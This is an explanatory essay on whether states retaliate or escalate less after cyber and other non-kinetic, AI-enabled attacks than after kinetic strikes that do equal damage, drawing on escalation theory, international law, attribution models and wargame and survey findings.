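# Do states escalate less or more when AI weapons cause no visible destruction?

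## What counts as an attack without visible destruction, and what counts as escalation?

A kinetic attack, such as a bombing, missile strike or shooting, uses physical force. A non-kinetic attack uses other means, such as malicious code, jamming, corrupted data or deception, even if it results in physical damage. Artificial intelligence makes many non-kinetic attacks cheaper and faster. Researchers in international security disagree about whether governments respond more mildly to these attacks than to bombs.

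Suppose a missile hits the main substation of a large city and the lights go out. On the same night, in another country, intruders get into the grid operator's control software and open the circuit breakers, blacking out a city of the same size for just as long. The first government can show the world a crater, while the second has dark windows and a server log. How does each government respond?

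On the effects-based view, the response depends on the damage, so a missile strike and an AI attack that do equal damage should draw roughly the same response. On the means-based view, the type of weapon also matters, and the missile should draw the harsher response even if the damage is equal. Some scholars suspect the reverse, that an attack the victim only half understands could provoke the stronger reaction.

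### Four features of an attack

The two blackouts differ in more than the weapon. The missile destroyed transformers, while the code only switched equipment off. The missile also left a crater that anyone with a phone can film, and radar will usually show where it came from, whereas a server log may not identify the attacker. If the two governments respond differently, any of these differences could be the reason, which weakens the comparison.

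It helps to distinguish four features of an attack: the means used, the physical damage, how visible that damage is to outsiders such as voters and allies, and how certain the victim is about who attacked. People conflate them because they usually occur in the same combinations. A typical hack does little physical damage and leaves the victim unsure who did it, whereas a typical missile strike does a lot of damage and is easy to attribute.

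A cyberattack can kill. The Congressional Research Service's *Use of Force in Cyberspace* (2021) cites examples from Harold Koh, a former legal adviser to the US State Department: code that triggers a meltdown at a nuclear plant, opens a dam and floods the land below, or crashes aircraft by interfering with air traffic control. A bombing raid can also stay partly hidden. *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone* (Sukin and Hedgecock, 2026) notes that Israel struck Syria's al-Kibar nuclear facility in 2007 and then kept silent about it for over a decade.

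| Attack | Means | Physical damage | Visible to outsiders? | Attacker certain? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Missile on a substation | Kinetic | Wrecked equipment, perhaps deaths | Yes | Usually |
| Code that opens the grid's breakers | Non-kinetic | Little or none | The outage is, the cause isn't | Often in doubt |
| Code that opens a dam | Non-kinetic | Flooding, perhaps deaths | Yes | Often in doubt |
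| Israel's 2007 strike on al-Kibar | Kinetic | A destroyed facility | Barely, at first | Yes, but Israel stayed silent |

The last row shows why we need the term "deniability" as well as "certainty". Deniability is an attacker's ability to disclaim an attack, even when most observers know who did it. Sukin and Hedgecock point out that there was hardly any question where the "little green men" in Ukraine came from, yet the lack of insignia on their uniforms let Russia deny sending them. Attribution, which means establishing and sometimes publicly stating who carried out an attack, can also stall even when the victim is sure who did it. After a hack, publishing the proof may reveal how the victim detects intruders or draw attention to an unfixed flaw.

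### Which AI-enabled operations can do physical harm?

An AI-enabled operation is a hostile state operation in which AI systems do a substantial part of the planning, targeting or execution. That definition takes in a bombing raid whose targets an algorithm picked, and such a raid is as kinetic as any other. The harder cases are the ones without an explosion. All of them except influence campaigns can break machines or injure people by a fairly short route:

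- Automated intrusion, in which software finds and exploits flaws in a network with little human help. If the network runs a pipeline or a power grid, the intruder can damage equipment. If it holds only files, the victim loses data or service.
- Jamming, which drowns out radio or satellite signals. Jamming breaks nothing by itself, but an aircraft or ship that loses its position can crash.
- Corrupted data, meaning altered records, sensor readings or training data for an AI model. Any harm comes later, when somebody relies on the data: a doctor reads the wrong blood type, or an air-defence crew misidentifies an airliner.
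- Influence campaigns, which use invented people, images and voices to persuade or confuse a population. If violence follows, human beings who believed the material commit it.
- Sabotage of a rival's computers, including those that train its AI systems. At the mild end a saboteur spoils a training run, and the owner may put it down to bad luck. At the other end the saboteur disables the cooling and ruins the hardware.

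The same label can therefore cover an annoyance and a disaster. "A cyberattack" tells a government very little about how badly it has suffered.

### Ladders and thresholds

Much writing on escalation goes back to the ladder in *On Escalation* (1965), by the American nuclear strategist Herman Kahn. The ladder has forty-four rungs and six thresholds. A review in The Harvard Crimson (1965) described the bottom as an "ostensible crisis", in which neither side takes the other's demands seriously, and the top as "spasm war", in which a nation fires its whole arsenal. According to Prospect magazine, the lowest three rungs consist of diplomatic gestures and solemn declarations, followed by the "Don't Rock the Boat Threshold" and then a traditional crisis. Most of the rungs involve nuclear weapons, so few cover the kind of conflict that a hacked power grid might start. Kahn offered the ladder as a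 list of options and denied that states had to climb it. In a passage reprinted by the Hudson Institute, Kahn wrote that many paths lead from a low-level crisis to all-out war and that none of them is inevitable.

But the ladder metaphor has faults. In *Understanding Escalation*, a RAND Corporation study for the US Army, Mazarr, Massicot and colleagues (2025) object that anyone who uses it has to assume that both sides see the same rungs, put them in the same order and agree on which one they are standing on. They add that the metaphor makes escalation look easy to control, because people don't climb ladders by accident.

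Mazarr and colleagues adopt an older RAND definition, under which escalation is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold at least one participant considers significant. A tenth air raid like the previous nine is therefore not escalation. Because only one side needs to consider the threshold significant, a government can escalate without knowing it. In 1995, during an air campaign against Bosnian Serb forces, NATO planners used cruise missiles on an air-defence target because the missiles suited the job. Serb leaders saw the use of the new weapon as a major escalation.

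Strategists use the term "firebreak" for a gap between two kinds of weapon that decision-makers are reluctant to cross. Thomas Schelling, an economist known for his work on bargaining between nuclear powers, spent decades on the question of why nuclear weapons form such a threshold even when they would do no more damage than conventional ones. By the end of the 1950s, the United States could make nuclear weapons with a smaller yield than the largest conventional explosives. Some military planners thought the nuclear taboo should not cover these small bombs, but it did, because by then "size was no excuse from the curse", as Schelling (2005) put it in *An Astonishing Sixty Years*.

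Schelling argues in *Arms and Influence* (1966), excerpted at length in the Isegoria blog post *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026), that enemies who can't negotiate can still both arrive at the rule "no gas", while "some gas" raises endless questions about how much, where and against whom. An all-or-nothing line holds because everyone expects everyone else to notice when somebody crosses it, and it can weaken if those expectations change. Critics raised this objection to the neutron bomb, a small nuclear weapon that would kill people while doing comparatively little damage to buildings. They feared that armies would be tempted to use it because it was milder, and that this would blur the line against using larger bombs.

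Nobody has drawn a comparably clear line for cyber operations. In *Thresholds in Cyberspace* (2019), Jacquelyn Schneider, a political scientist at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, sketched an escalation ladder that put cyber operations with purely virtual effects near the bottom, beside sanctions, diplomacy and spying. Electronic warfare, which includes jamming, came higher, with covert military strikes and drone attacks. Blockade and invasion came higher still. Schneider marked the position of cyber operations as uncertain if they had violent, strategic or overt effects, or if they targeted nuclear command and control. A hack that cuts power to a whole city arguably belongs in that uncertain group.

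### The legal test

The United Nations Charter forbids states to use force against one another. That ban applies regardless of the means employed, according to *Scenario 17*, a legal analysis from the NATO-accredited Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE). To decide whether a cyber operation counts as force, international lawyers compare its scale and effects with those of a traditional military operation. Australia's government endorsed this comparison in a 2020 statement quoted in CCDCOE's *Use of force*. The *Tallinn Manual on the International Law Applicable to Cyber Warfare*, which twenty legal scholars and practitioners produced under Michael Schmitt, also bases its test on whether the effects are analogous to those of a kinetic attack.

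A higher bar is the "armed attack", which gives the victim a right to use force in self-defence. Most commentators reserve the term for grave uses of force, typically ones that kill or injure people or damage or destroy property. CCDCOE's *Self defence* explains that the United States is an outlier in holding that any illegal use of force gives the victim this right.

Under this test, the two blackouts would probably be classified differently. The missile destroyed property in another state by military means, and few lawyers would hesitate to call that an armed attack. For the hack, CCDCOE's *Scenario 03*, on a cyber operation against a power grid, treats the lack of destructive effects as a strong reason not to use the term. The answer might change if hospital patients had died because of the blackout, but economic hardship alone does not qualify as an armed attack. It is also easier to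 show that a state's interests have suffered when the consequences are quantifiable, and the Congressional Research Service's *Use of Force in Cyberspace* (2024) observes that damage from a cyber event is difficult to quantify.

An operation below both thresholds can still be illegal, for instance if it violates sovereignty or the rule against intervening in another state's affairs. The test determines only what a government may lawfully do. Governments often decline to use force that the law would allow, and they sometimes use force illegally.

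### Three ways to measure a response

Retaliation is any hostile response to an attack, at whatever level of force. A claim that states respond "less" to hacks could mean that they retaliate less often, that they retaliate with lower intensity (less force), or that they escalate less, crossing fewer thresholds. One of these can fall while another rises.

Suppose, in the two-city example, that the government that suffered the missile strike fires twenty missiles at the attacker's substations and the government that suffered the hack fires one. Both retaliated, so they tie on the first measure. The hacked government's response was much less intense, but it was more escalatory because it moved from code to explosives, a threshold almost anyone would recognise, while the other government answered missiles with missiles.

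Sukin and Hedgecock make a related point with an imaginary ten-step ladder. Moving from step 1 to step 2 and from step 9 to step 10 both count as escalation, but the results have almost nothing in common. To interpret a claim that cyberattacks "do" or "don't" escalate, readers need to know which quantity the researcher measured.

### How researchers study responses

Governments rarely explain their decisions about secret attacks, so much of the evidence comes from people who are asked to imagine making them. In a wargame, players act as decision-makers in a simulated crisis. The organisers write a scenario, divide the players into teams and tell each team what forces it has. Each team debates and picks a move, umpires decide the consequences, and play continues from the new situation. A veteran of Cold War crisis games told WGBH, the Boston public broadcaster, that the designers tried to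 give teams situations that called for fairly aggressive action, then studied how the two sides used their imaginary forces. To turn a wargame into an experiment, researchers run the same scenario with many groups and change one detail, such as whether the attack was a cyberattack or a missile strike. The main advantage is that researchers can study the players' arguments as well as their choices. But a game takes a roomful of people several hours, yields few data points because teammates influence one another, and doesn't expose players to the consequences of a real war.

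A survey experiment gives less rich evidence, but its results can be compared numerically. Researchers randomly assign each respondent one version of a short description of an event, then compare the answers. Sukin and Hedgecock gave 735 cadets at the US Military Academy one of six versions of a story about an attack on American forces in Somalia. The attacker was the Iranian army, an insurgent group sponsored by Iran or an insurgent group with no named sponsor, and the attack was either a "cyberattack" or an "armed attack". Every version had four US soldiers and eight Somali civilians as casualties. The cadets then picked one response from a menu that ran from doing nothing, through denunciation, sanctions and a cyber operation, to a kinetic operation, with a choice of target for most of these. Because the versions were assigned at random, any difference in the average answers larger than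 chance would produce must come from the changed words.

The menu of responses affects how often a choice counts as escalation, though. Sukin and Hedgecock ranked a cyberattack as less severe than an armed attack by the same actor, so they counted a kinetic reply to the cyberattack as escalation and a kinetic reply to the armed attack as proportional. A cadet choosing at random would therefore have escalated 43% of the time after a cyberattack by the Iranian-sponsored group and 29% of the time after an armed attack by it. Sukin and Hedgecock point this out and compare their results with those expected from random choice.

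Holding casualties equal isolates the effect of the weapon, as a test of the means-based view requires, but it makes the cyberattack unusual, since most hacks injure nobody. A written story also does not reproduce visibility very well, because cadets only read about the armed attack or cyberattack and see no footage of the damage.

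## Why might an unseen attack provoke a weaker or a stronger response?

On the effects-based view, an unseen attack should provoke the same response as a visible one that does equal damage. If a government punishes missile strikes but not equally destructive cyberattacks, its rivals will switch to cyberattacks. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) cites a 2011 declaration in which the Obama administration promised to treat cyberattacks like any other threat. *The Role of Effects, Saliencies and Norms in US Cyberwar Doctrine* (Farrell and Glaser, 2017) also describes American doctrine as effects-based, but says it is less clear whether the doctrine makes room for norms or for "saliences", the conspicuous lines that both sides can see. It adds that some influential analysts worry that a kinetic reply to a cyberattack could be a dangerous escalation.

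Past restraint after hacks doesn't refute the view that states respond to how much damage an attack does, since most hacks do little physical damage. The view fails only if researchers hold the damage equal and still find that states respond consistently more weakly or more strongly to unseen attacks than to visible ones.

### Reasons to hold back

People who believe in a firebreak between hacking and bombing expect the victim of a hack to respond with hacking, sanctions or diplomacy, but not explosives. Because the firebreak depends on the kind of weapon, it should hold even when the victim knows who attacked and the damage is widely seen. The theory would be wrong if governments bombed in response to hacks about as readily as in response to equally damaging bombs. Sukin and Hedgecock think it is incomplete at best. They think it explains why states favour hacking and proxies (armed groups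 that fight on a state's behalf), but not how such conflicts escalate. They expect gradual escalation that often stays below the firebreak but sometimes crosses it.

Replies might also stay small because the victim has nothing better ready. *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (Healey and Jervis, 2020) cites work by Erica Borghard and Shawn Lonergan, who argue that a cyber weapon may not be ready when a crisis breaks out, that its effects are uncertain and often limited, and that using it reveals a flaw the other side can then fix. Jackie Schneider made a similar point in an interview with The Record, *Wargames director Jackie Schneider on why cyber...*. A plan to bomb a building stays usable because the building hardly changes, but a cyberattack that worked two hours ago may fail now. To an outside observer, a shortage of usable weapons would look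 just like a firebreak. To tell them apart, a researcher could give the victim a powerful cyber weapon and see whether it replies more strongly.

Schneider's own explanation for restraint is about emotion. In the early 2010s, many people feared that hacking would start conflicts because it was easy and hard to trace. When Schneider later ran wargames, hacks made players anxious but did not make them want to respond violently. Schneider's "hunch" is that the effects are virtual and hard to grasp: "You don't drop a cyberattack and then something explodes." If that is right, a filmed refinery fire caused by a hack should draw about as much anger as a bomb, and a bomb that falls where nobody can film it should draw less.

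Schneider adds that someone has to work out whether the failure was an accident or an attack, which creates emotional distance. This work also takes time, and the delay could matter even to officials who were never angry. Baliga and colleagues give the example of Stuxnet, the American and Israeli computer worm that made centrifuges malfunction at Iran's Natanz nuclear site for more than a year. The Iranians blamed faulty parts, incompetent engineers or saboteurs at home, and a government can't retaliate for an attack it hasn't noticed. If delay is what restrains governments, we should expect them to respond quickly to a hack that the attacker claims within the hour and slowly to an anonymous bombing.

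The time needed to identify an attacker helps prevent escalation only if officials wait before responding. In 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible military action over weapons inspections in Iraq, the Pentagon found intruders in its networks and traced them to Abu Dhabi. Investigators at first blamed Iraq, and the United States sent a strike team there. The intruders turned out to be three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

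### Secrecy that suits both sides

Austin Carson, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, offers a different account in *Secret Wars* (2018), summarised by Goddard (2020) in *Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars*. A state that secretly joins someone else's war avoids pressure from its own hawks, who can't demand more force in a war they don't know about. By acting in secret, it also signals to the enemy that it wants to limit the war. The enemy may then help keep the secret for the same reasons.

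During the Korean War, the Soviet Union secretly sent an estimated 40,000 to 70,000 people to fly aircraft and man anti-aircraft guns. They took part in every major air battle from late 1950 to spring 1953 and, according to Soviet records, shot down 1,097 enemy aircraft. American intelligence soon detected them, but the US government chose to say nothing. John Schuessler, a reviewer in Goddard's roundtable, reports that Carson's theory correctly accounts for 12 of the 16 interventions in the book.

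Carson's theory covers Soviet airmen who used guns, so it is not specific to non-kinetic weapons. It implies that a secret bombing should draw as mild a response as a secret hack, and that restraint should weaken once somebody officially admits the attack. If an open admission left the response unchanged, Carson would be wrong. A newspaper story may not be enough to weaken restraint, since governments sometimes keep up the pretence long after the press has found out. Similarly, the residents of a blacked-out city can see that the lights are off, but their government may still be able to call it a technical fault.

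Schuessler finds a tension in Carson's theory, which needs a wider war to be so ruinous that every major power wants to avoid it, and also likely enough that they all go to great lengths to prevent it. He asks why hawks have so much influence if the war would be that ruinous. He suspects that the major powers had only moderate interests at stake and could accept losing these wars. In that case, the low stakes may explain much of the restraint that Carson credits to secrecy. Dan Reiter, another reviewer, adds that the military task limits a state's options. In late 1950 a small hidden force could not have rescued North Korea, so China sent a huge one and accepted the risk of American attacks on its territory.

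### Reasons to hit harder

Officials who don't understand a weapon may assume the worst about it. Sukin and Hedgecock review research suggesting that leaders who can't tell how an exploit works overestimate their ability to manage the threat and crave decisive action to regain control. Armed forces that prefer offence and technologies that shorten decision time may make this worse. On this theory, a strange weapon should provoke more force than a familiar one that does the same damage, and officials who understand hacking should be calmer than those who don't.

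Some scholars predict that people who don't know what has happened will respond with force out of fear, while others predict that they will hesitate. Both groups can explain almost any result afterwards. The fear theory is testable only if its supporters say beforehand when not knowing leads to force and when it leads to hesitation.

Healey and Jervis think the answer depends on the situation. In calm times, they argue, hacking acts as a "pressure release", because it lets leaders do something without killing anyone. In an acute crisis it makes escalation more likely, which they call the "escalation inversion". Each side believes that a surprise cyberattack could blind or cripple the other, and knows that its own cyber weapons may soon stop working because the enemy may fix the flaws they depend on. If war looks likely anyway, a side that waits risks losing the weapon and being struck first.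 They say it hardly matters whether such a strike would work, as long as leaders believe it would. They compare cyber weapons to the mobilisation timetables of 1914.

This theory predicts that governments will largely ignore an intrusion in a quiet year but treat the same intrusion as the start of a war during a standoff. An acute crisis with extensive hacking in which neither side felt pressure to act quickly would be evidence against it. Healey and Jervis point out that states have developed their hacking since 1991, in a period when the major powers avoided fighting each other by any means. The restraint that people attribute to cyber weapons may simply reflect that period. Lawrence Freedman, a historian of strategy whom they cite, doubts that striking first would achieve much. Code doesn't occupy territory, and the victim would be expected to respond, perhaps with conventional forces,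 even while struggling to restore power.

A third argument concerns attacks that will continue unless somebody stops them. Sukin and Hedgecock describe the victim's choices after an attack that the attacker can deny. If the victim does nothing, the attacker learns that it can act freely below a certain level. If the victim replies in kind, the attacker suffers little, because states lose little in this sort of conflict. Hitting a proxy barely hurts its sponsor. Escalation is then the only option that might deter the attacker.

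Sukin and Hedgecock expect the escalation to be limited. A step up the escalation ladder has minor consequences near the bottom and severe ones near the top, so they expect states to escalate more often when a conflict is at a low level. They also expect states to escalate gradually, since answering a limited hack by bombing a major base might convince the enemy that war was inevitable. They therefore predict that deniable attacks will lead to escalation more often than open ones but draw less intense retaliation. Their argument would fail if victims of repeated deniable attacks kept ignoring them or responding in kind.

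### The stability-instability paradox

The same reasoning leads to a well-known puzzle from the nuclear age, that fear of all-out war can make smaller attacks safer to carry out. Two nuclear powers that fear such a war will both be very careful about major escalation, and each knows that the other is careful too. So each can attack the other in small ways, fairly confident that the victim won't jump to a level that could destroy them both.

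Some scholars see a looser version of this between conventional war and hacking. If states are sure that no one will answer a cyberattack with bombs, they will launch more cyberattacks. Healey and Jervis are therefore not much reassured by survey evidence that Americans want milder retaliation for a cyberattack than for an equally damaging bombing. They suggest that an adversary might try a surprise cyberattack if it expects the United States not to take it too seriously.

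The paradox holds only while attackers trust that escalation has an upper limit. An attacker who thinks a run of small attacks could end in bombing has a reason to be careful from the start. Leaders who believe the system will stay stable whatever they do may also act carelessly enough to destabilise it.

### A rule for deciding whether to hit back

A state may hold back because it is unsure who attacked it, even if there is no firebreak and an unseen attack causes as much anger as a visible one. A simple rule with invented numbers illustrates this.

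Let p be the chance that the suspect is guilty, B the benefit of punishing a guilty state, W the cost of punishing an innocent one and C the expected cost of counter-retaliation. Retaliation is worthwhile if

pB − (1 − p)W − C > 0,

which rearranges to

p > (W + C) / (B + W).

With B = 10, W = 8 and C = 4, the bar is 12/18, or about 0.67. If the suspect can't hit back hard, so that C = 1, the bar falls to 0.5. If C = 10, the bar reaches 1, and the victim won't retaliate even when it is certain.

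Suppose the victim can choose between an air strike and a cyber reply. The air strike has the values above, with C = 4. The cyber reply is lower on all three, with B = 4, W = 2 and C = 1. The table shows what each option is worth at different levels of confidence.

| Chance the suspect is guilty | Value of an air strike | Value of a cyber reply | Best choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.95 | 5.1 | 2.7 | Air strike |
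| 0.70 | 0.6 | 1.2 | Cyber reply |
| 0.60 | −1.2 | 0.6 | Cyber reply |
| 0.40 | −4.8 | −0.6 | Do nothing |

A missile's flight path might show clearly who fired it, while a muddled server log might leave doubt about who was behind a hack. The victim might then answer the missile with an air strike and the hack with a hack, even if it considered only the damage and how sure it was of the attacker's guilt. An observer could easily mistake this for a firebreak, meaning a reluctance to answer a cyberattack with physical force.

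The 0.70 row shows a drawback of having a mild option. Without the cyber reply, the victim would have launched the air strike, so the option reduces the attacker's punishment. At 0.60 the option increases the punishment, because the attacker would otherwise have received none. Baliga and colleagues also conclude, more generally, that adding a weaker weapon to a defender's arsenal can strengthen or weaken deterrence. In their model a more destructive weapon always strengthens it, but they acknowledge that the model can't capture some objections, such as the danger of making the first use of nuclear weapons seem normal.

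The rule leaves out a good deal, including anger and reputation. Anger might make revenge worth having for its own sake, which would raise B, or it might make officials careless about whether they have the right culprit. Doing nothing can also make a government look weak. If inaction costs 3, the bar for the air strike drops from 0.67 to 0.5. *Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame* (Edwards, Furnas and colleagues, 2017) includes such a cost in a similar rule. That rule concerns whether the attacker is vulnerable to blame, meaning that the victim can actually hurt it. An accusation with nothing behind it can also make the victim look weak. The paper mentions that Japan didn't directly accuse China when China cut off exports of rare earths, which Japanese electronics firms needed, to make Japan release a fishing-boat captain.

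### How better attribution can backfire

The rule's biggest omission is that it treats p as fixed. In practice, p depends on how often each suspect attacks, and suspects adjust to what the victim can detect. Baliga and colleagues include this in a model where several potential attackers face one defender, who sees an unreliable signal of whether an attack took place and who was responsible. The defender may miss an attack, blame the wrong state or react to a false alarm. Baliga and colleagues set the defender's loss from punishing an innocent state so that the threshold for retaliation is 1 − y, where y is the benefit of retaliating.

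Attackers can therefore hide behind each other. If North Korea hacks more often, it becomes a more likely suspect after any hack, so other attackers draw less suspicion and have less to fear. According to American authorities, Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics.

Some improvements in attribution also lead to more attacks. Baliga and colleagues show this with a made-up example in which North Korea is the only suspect. American analysts see traffic from North Korean servers three-quarters of the time when North Korea attacks, and a quarter of the time when nobody does. The United States retaliates only if it is at least 50% sure. North Korea therefore attacks at one opportunity in four, which makes the traffic exactly 50% likely to mean an attack. If it attacked more often, the Americans would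 retaliate whenever they saw the traffic and attacking wouldn't be worthwhile, but at any lower rate they would never retaliate, so North Korea could attack without being punished.

Then the analysts discover a snippet of code that only North Korea uses, and they can find it in a quarter of North Korean attacks. Whenever they find it, the United States retaliates, but a one-in-four risk is too small to deter North Korea by itself. Traffic without the snippet is now weaker evidence of an attack, because a real attack might well have contained it. At the old rate of attack, such traffic would be only 40% likely to mean an attack, so the Americans would hold back. North Korea can therefore attack more often. The better evidence raises its rate of attack from one opportunity in four to one in three, the point at which traffic without the snippet is again 50% likely to mean an attack.

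Detecting more attacks can also backfire if the defender can't tell who carried out the extra ones. In a second invented example, Iran faces Israel and Saudi Arabia, and retaliates when it is at least 75% sure who attacked. At first it misses a third of Israeli attacks. Then it learns to detect them all, but the newly detected attacks look Saudi. Iran can no longer trust signs of a Saudi attack, so it stops punishing Saudi Arabia, which then attacks more. Attacks that look Israeli are now more likely to be Saudi, so Iran stops punishing Israel too. In the end, both attack whenever they can and Iran never retaliates.

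These proofs show that such cases can occur, but not how often they do. They also assume that attackers know what the defender can detect, since a secret improvement can't hurt the defender. Other improvements always help in the model, such as reducing false alarms or detecting more attacks by attackers the defender can identify. A defender can also reduce attacks by committing in advance to a policy of retaliation, though the best policy may be gentler after especially ambiguous attacks. Using a different model, Edwards and colleagues find that a victim rarely gains from improving its own attribution. To deter an attacker, it has to reduce what the attacker gains or increase what the attacker loses when blamed.

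### Predictions compared

The table compares the response to a hack with the response to a bomb that does the same damage. The stability-instability paradox has no row because it concerns how often states attack.

| Theory | Likelihood of retaliation | Intensity | Escalation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Effects-based view | Same | Same | Same, unless any move from code to bombs counts |
| Firebreak | About the same | Lower | Less, as replies stay non-kinetic |
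| Little anger | Lower | Lower | Less |
| Time lost in tracing | Lower, or later | Lower | Less |
| Secrecy | Lower while nobody admits the attack | Lower | Less |
| Doubt about guilt (the decision rule) | Lower if confidence falls below the bar | Lower, if a milder option exists | Less |
| Fear of the unknown | Higher | Higher | More |
| Pressure to strike first | Higher in a crisis | Higher in a crisis | More in a crisis, little in calm times |
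| Need to punish (Sukin and Hedgecock) | Higher | Lower | More often, in small steps |

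## Do wargame players hit back after cyberattacks?

American players have often declined to retaliate for cyberattacks, even when they knew who was responsible. In one set of six games, no US team retaliated. Players in other games have hit back, most forcefully after a cyberattack that killed thousands of people in the United States.

### Six games at the Naval War College

Between 2011 and 2016, the US Naval War College ran strategic wargames with 150 to 200 government experts and senior leaders. *What War Games Tell Us About the Use of Cyber Weapons* (Schneider, 2018) compares six of them. Each game put the US team in a crisis and let it use any instrument of national power. The adversary, crisis intensity and players varied from game to game.

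In all six games the adversary launched large cyberattacks, the worst of which had effects in allied countries comparable to those of nuclear weapons. None of the US teams retaliated. The organisers had told the players who was responsible, so doubt about the culprit can't explain the restraint. One player explained that "this is cyber—it's different psychologically."

The teams launched their own cyberattacks in five of the six games, but only after conventional weapons had caused destruction. They were more willing to put nuclear forces on alert than to launch a cyberattack, and they repeatedly said that a cyberattack might escalate the crisis, even to nuclear war. So the players thought cyber weapons too dangerous to use early, yet they didn't think an enemy's cyberattack required a response. If they had simply seen cyberattacks as a minor form of escalation, that would explain why they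 felt no need to respond to one, but not why they were reluctant to launch their own.

In the remaining game, the leader of the US team was extraordinarily willing to take risks and followed a strategy of "escalate to dominate". The team struck early with cyberattacks on domestic and military targets, then launched a large conventional offensive. Even this team was not retaliating for a cyberattack. Schneider concludes that a leader's personality and appetite for risk strongly affect when a country uses cyber weapons.

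Schneider suggests two possible reasons for the reluctance to use cyber weapons first. The United States may see itself as unusually vulnerable to hacking and unusually strong in conventional forces, with little to gain from starting a cyber conflict. Or the nuclear taboo may have spread to hacking because officials came to think of cyber weapons as similar to nuclear ones, partly through the influence of Strategic Command, the military headquarters responsible for American nuclear forces.

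Comparing cyberattacks to nuclear weapons doesn't explain why players failed to retaliate, since nobody expects a country to ignore a nuclear strike. Schneider again considers a purely American reason, that the strongest power can absorb a serious cyberattack because it has greater forces in reserve. Alternatively, virtual harm may arouse less emotion than physical harm, in which case we would expect people in other countries to hold back too.

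Players showed similar restraint against adversaries with very different cyber, conventional and nuclear forces, which suggests that the restraint came from the American side rather than from deterrence by a particular enemy. But all the teams represented the United States, so the games can't show whether this restraint is specific to Americans or common to people in general. Players may also have held back because, in a crisis sliding into war, they had more urgent things to respond to than a cyberattack.

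Schneider's later games had more varied players, including former heads of state, technology executives, and military cyber officers from Europe, Latin America, and the United States. Schneider told The Record that cyber experts and nuclear experts handled crises in much the same way. The cyber experts mainly differed on details, such as calling up the National Guard to help defend networks at home. This is some evidence against the theory that people respond forcefully to hacking because they don't understand it.

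Players at the Naval War College did not always show restraint either. ACC Docket's *How Cyber Wargames Help Businesses and the US Government Protect National Security*, a private-sector participant's account, describes a game held there in July 2019 for more than a hundred people from business, government and academia. The enemy attacked virtually every major bank and electric utility. According to the participant, the government players launched a cyber counterstrike calibrated to send a message and comply with international law. Their retaliation stayed within cyberspace, as the firebreak theory predicts. The game was called "Defend Forward", after a Pentagon policy of confronting hackers early, and the name may have encouraged players to act.

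### When a cyberattack kills Americans

*A Playbook for Winning the Cyber War* (Harding, Dickson and Pusztaszeri, 2025) reports three tabletop exercises that the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran to find out whether deaths would change the response to a cyberattack. Senior experts from government, industry, universities and think tanks played members of the US cabinet. Each exercise began with a huge cyberattack on the United States while the suspected attacker was threatening or fighting a neighbour.

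| Suspect | Cyberattack | Deaths | Certainty about the attacker | Main reaction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Russia | Blackout that left millions without heat in winter | A few, indirect | Very low | Disagreement over whether to wait for proof |
| China | Poisoning of Chicago's water | Some, with thousands made ill | Low | Search for a proportional cyber reply, with most attention on Taiwan |
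| Iran | Breach of the Hoover Dam | Thousands | High | Immediate calls for military strikes |

In the Russia exercise, one private security firm blamed the Russian government and another blamed activist hackers, while the National Security Agency had not reached a conclusion. Some participants wanted to accuse Russia anyway. Others said they couldn't ask allies to support the use of force without proof, though they worried waiting would make the United States look weak.

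Players faced other obstacles besides a lack of proof. Those playing cyber officials said they had no attack ready to launch against Russian infrastructure and would need weeks to prepare one. Others doubted that an attack would achieve much, because Russians are used to unreliable services. This fits the argument that states' responses to hacking stay small partly because they lack usable cyber weapons.

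The participants also had trouble deciding how much the deaths in the blackout mattered. The player acting as treasury secretary said that loss of life separated a real act of war from this attack. When another player pointed out that people had died, the treasury secretary dismissed those deaths as indirect. Harding and colleagues assume that the same officials would clearly have considered a bomb that killed a dozen people in Chicago an act of war. They are probably right, but they didn't test this in an exercise.

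In the Iran exercise, by contrast, participants said that "nothing less than a kinetic strike will do" and suggested sinking the entire Iranian navy. They used the word "kinetic" 20 times, compared with six times in the China exercise and twice in the Russia one. If there is a firebreak between hacking and bombing, it didn't hold once thousands of Americans were dead and the players were confident that a weaker country had killed them.

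The exercise with the most deaths also had the most certainty about the attacker and the least dangerous opponent, so any of the three could explain the harsher response. Harding and colleagues say they would like to run more games to separate their effects.

The contrast with Schneider's six games is also hard to interpret. Players in those games knew who had attacked them and still didn't retaliate, even for catastrophic effects. But Schneider describes those effects as occurring in allied countries, whereas the Hoover Dam is in the United States. The CSIS exercises also asked participants specifically how to respond to a cyberattack, while the cyberattacks in the Naval War College games were part of a larger military crisis.

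One participant in the CSIS exercises argued against a cyber or covert reply because the American public wouldn't know it had happened, and wanted something physical that people could see. Others disagreed that the public needed a sharp retaliation. But if leaders think voters need to see the reply, they could choose bombs even after an attack that caused no visible destruction.

### Do cyber options calm a crisis?

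Benjamin Jensen, a scholar at American University and Marine Corps University, has for years run games on how states use cyber operations in a crisis. He and David Banks, also of American University, described an early set of these games in the political science blog The Monkey Cage (2018). In their game *Island Intercept*, military officers and students played the United States or China in a dispute in the South China Sea. The players often tried to de-escalate and rarely used offensive cyber operations. Those playing China tended to wait, gather intelligence and lobby diplomatically.

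Jensen and Banks then turned the game into a survey of 800 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. About 52% chose to de-escalate, 30% chose minor diplomatic or economic escalation, and 18% chose offensive cyber operations. The survey asked what a state should do in an international crisis, so it measured how willing people were to use cyber weapons. The results are closer to Schneider's finding about first use than to the finding about retaliation, although people sometimes read them as the share who would retaliate after a cyberattack.

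A second game, *Netwar*, was set in a weak and corrupt state, where players represented the government, a paramilitary group, a multinational company or a network of hackers and activists. The government players tended to use offensive cyber operations against their domestic opponents. In a related survey, authoritarian governments escalated to cyber operations 35% of the time, compared with 18% for democracies. Results from players who represent the United States may therefore not apply to its rivals, although the survey only shows how respondents think authoritarian governments behave.

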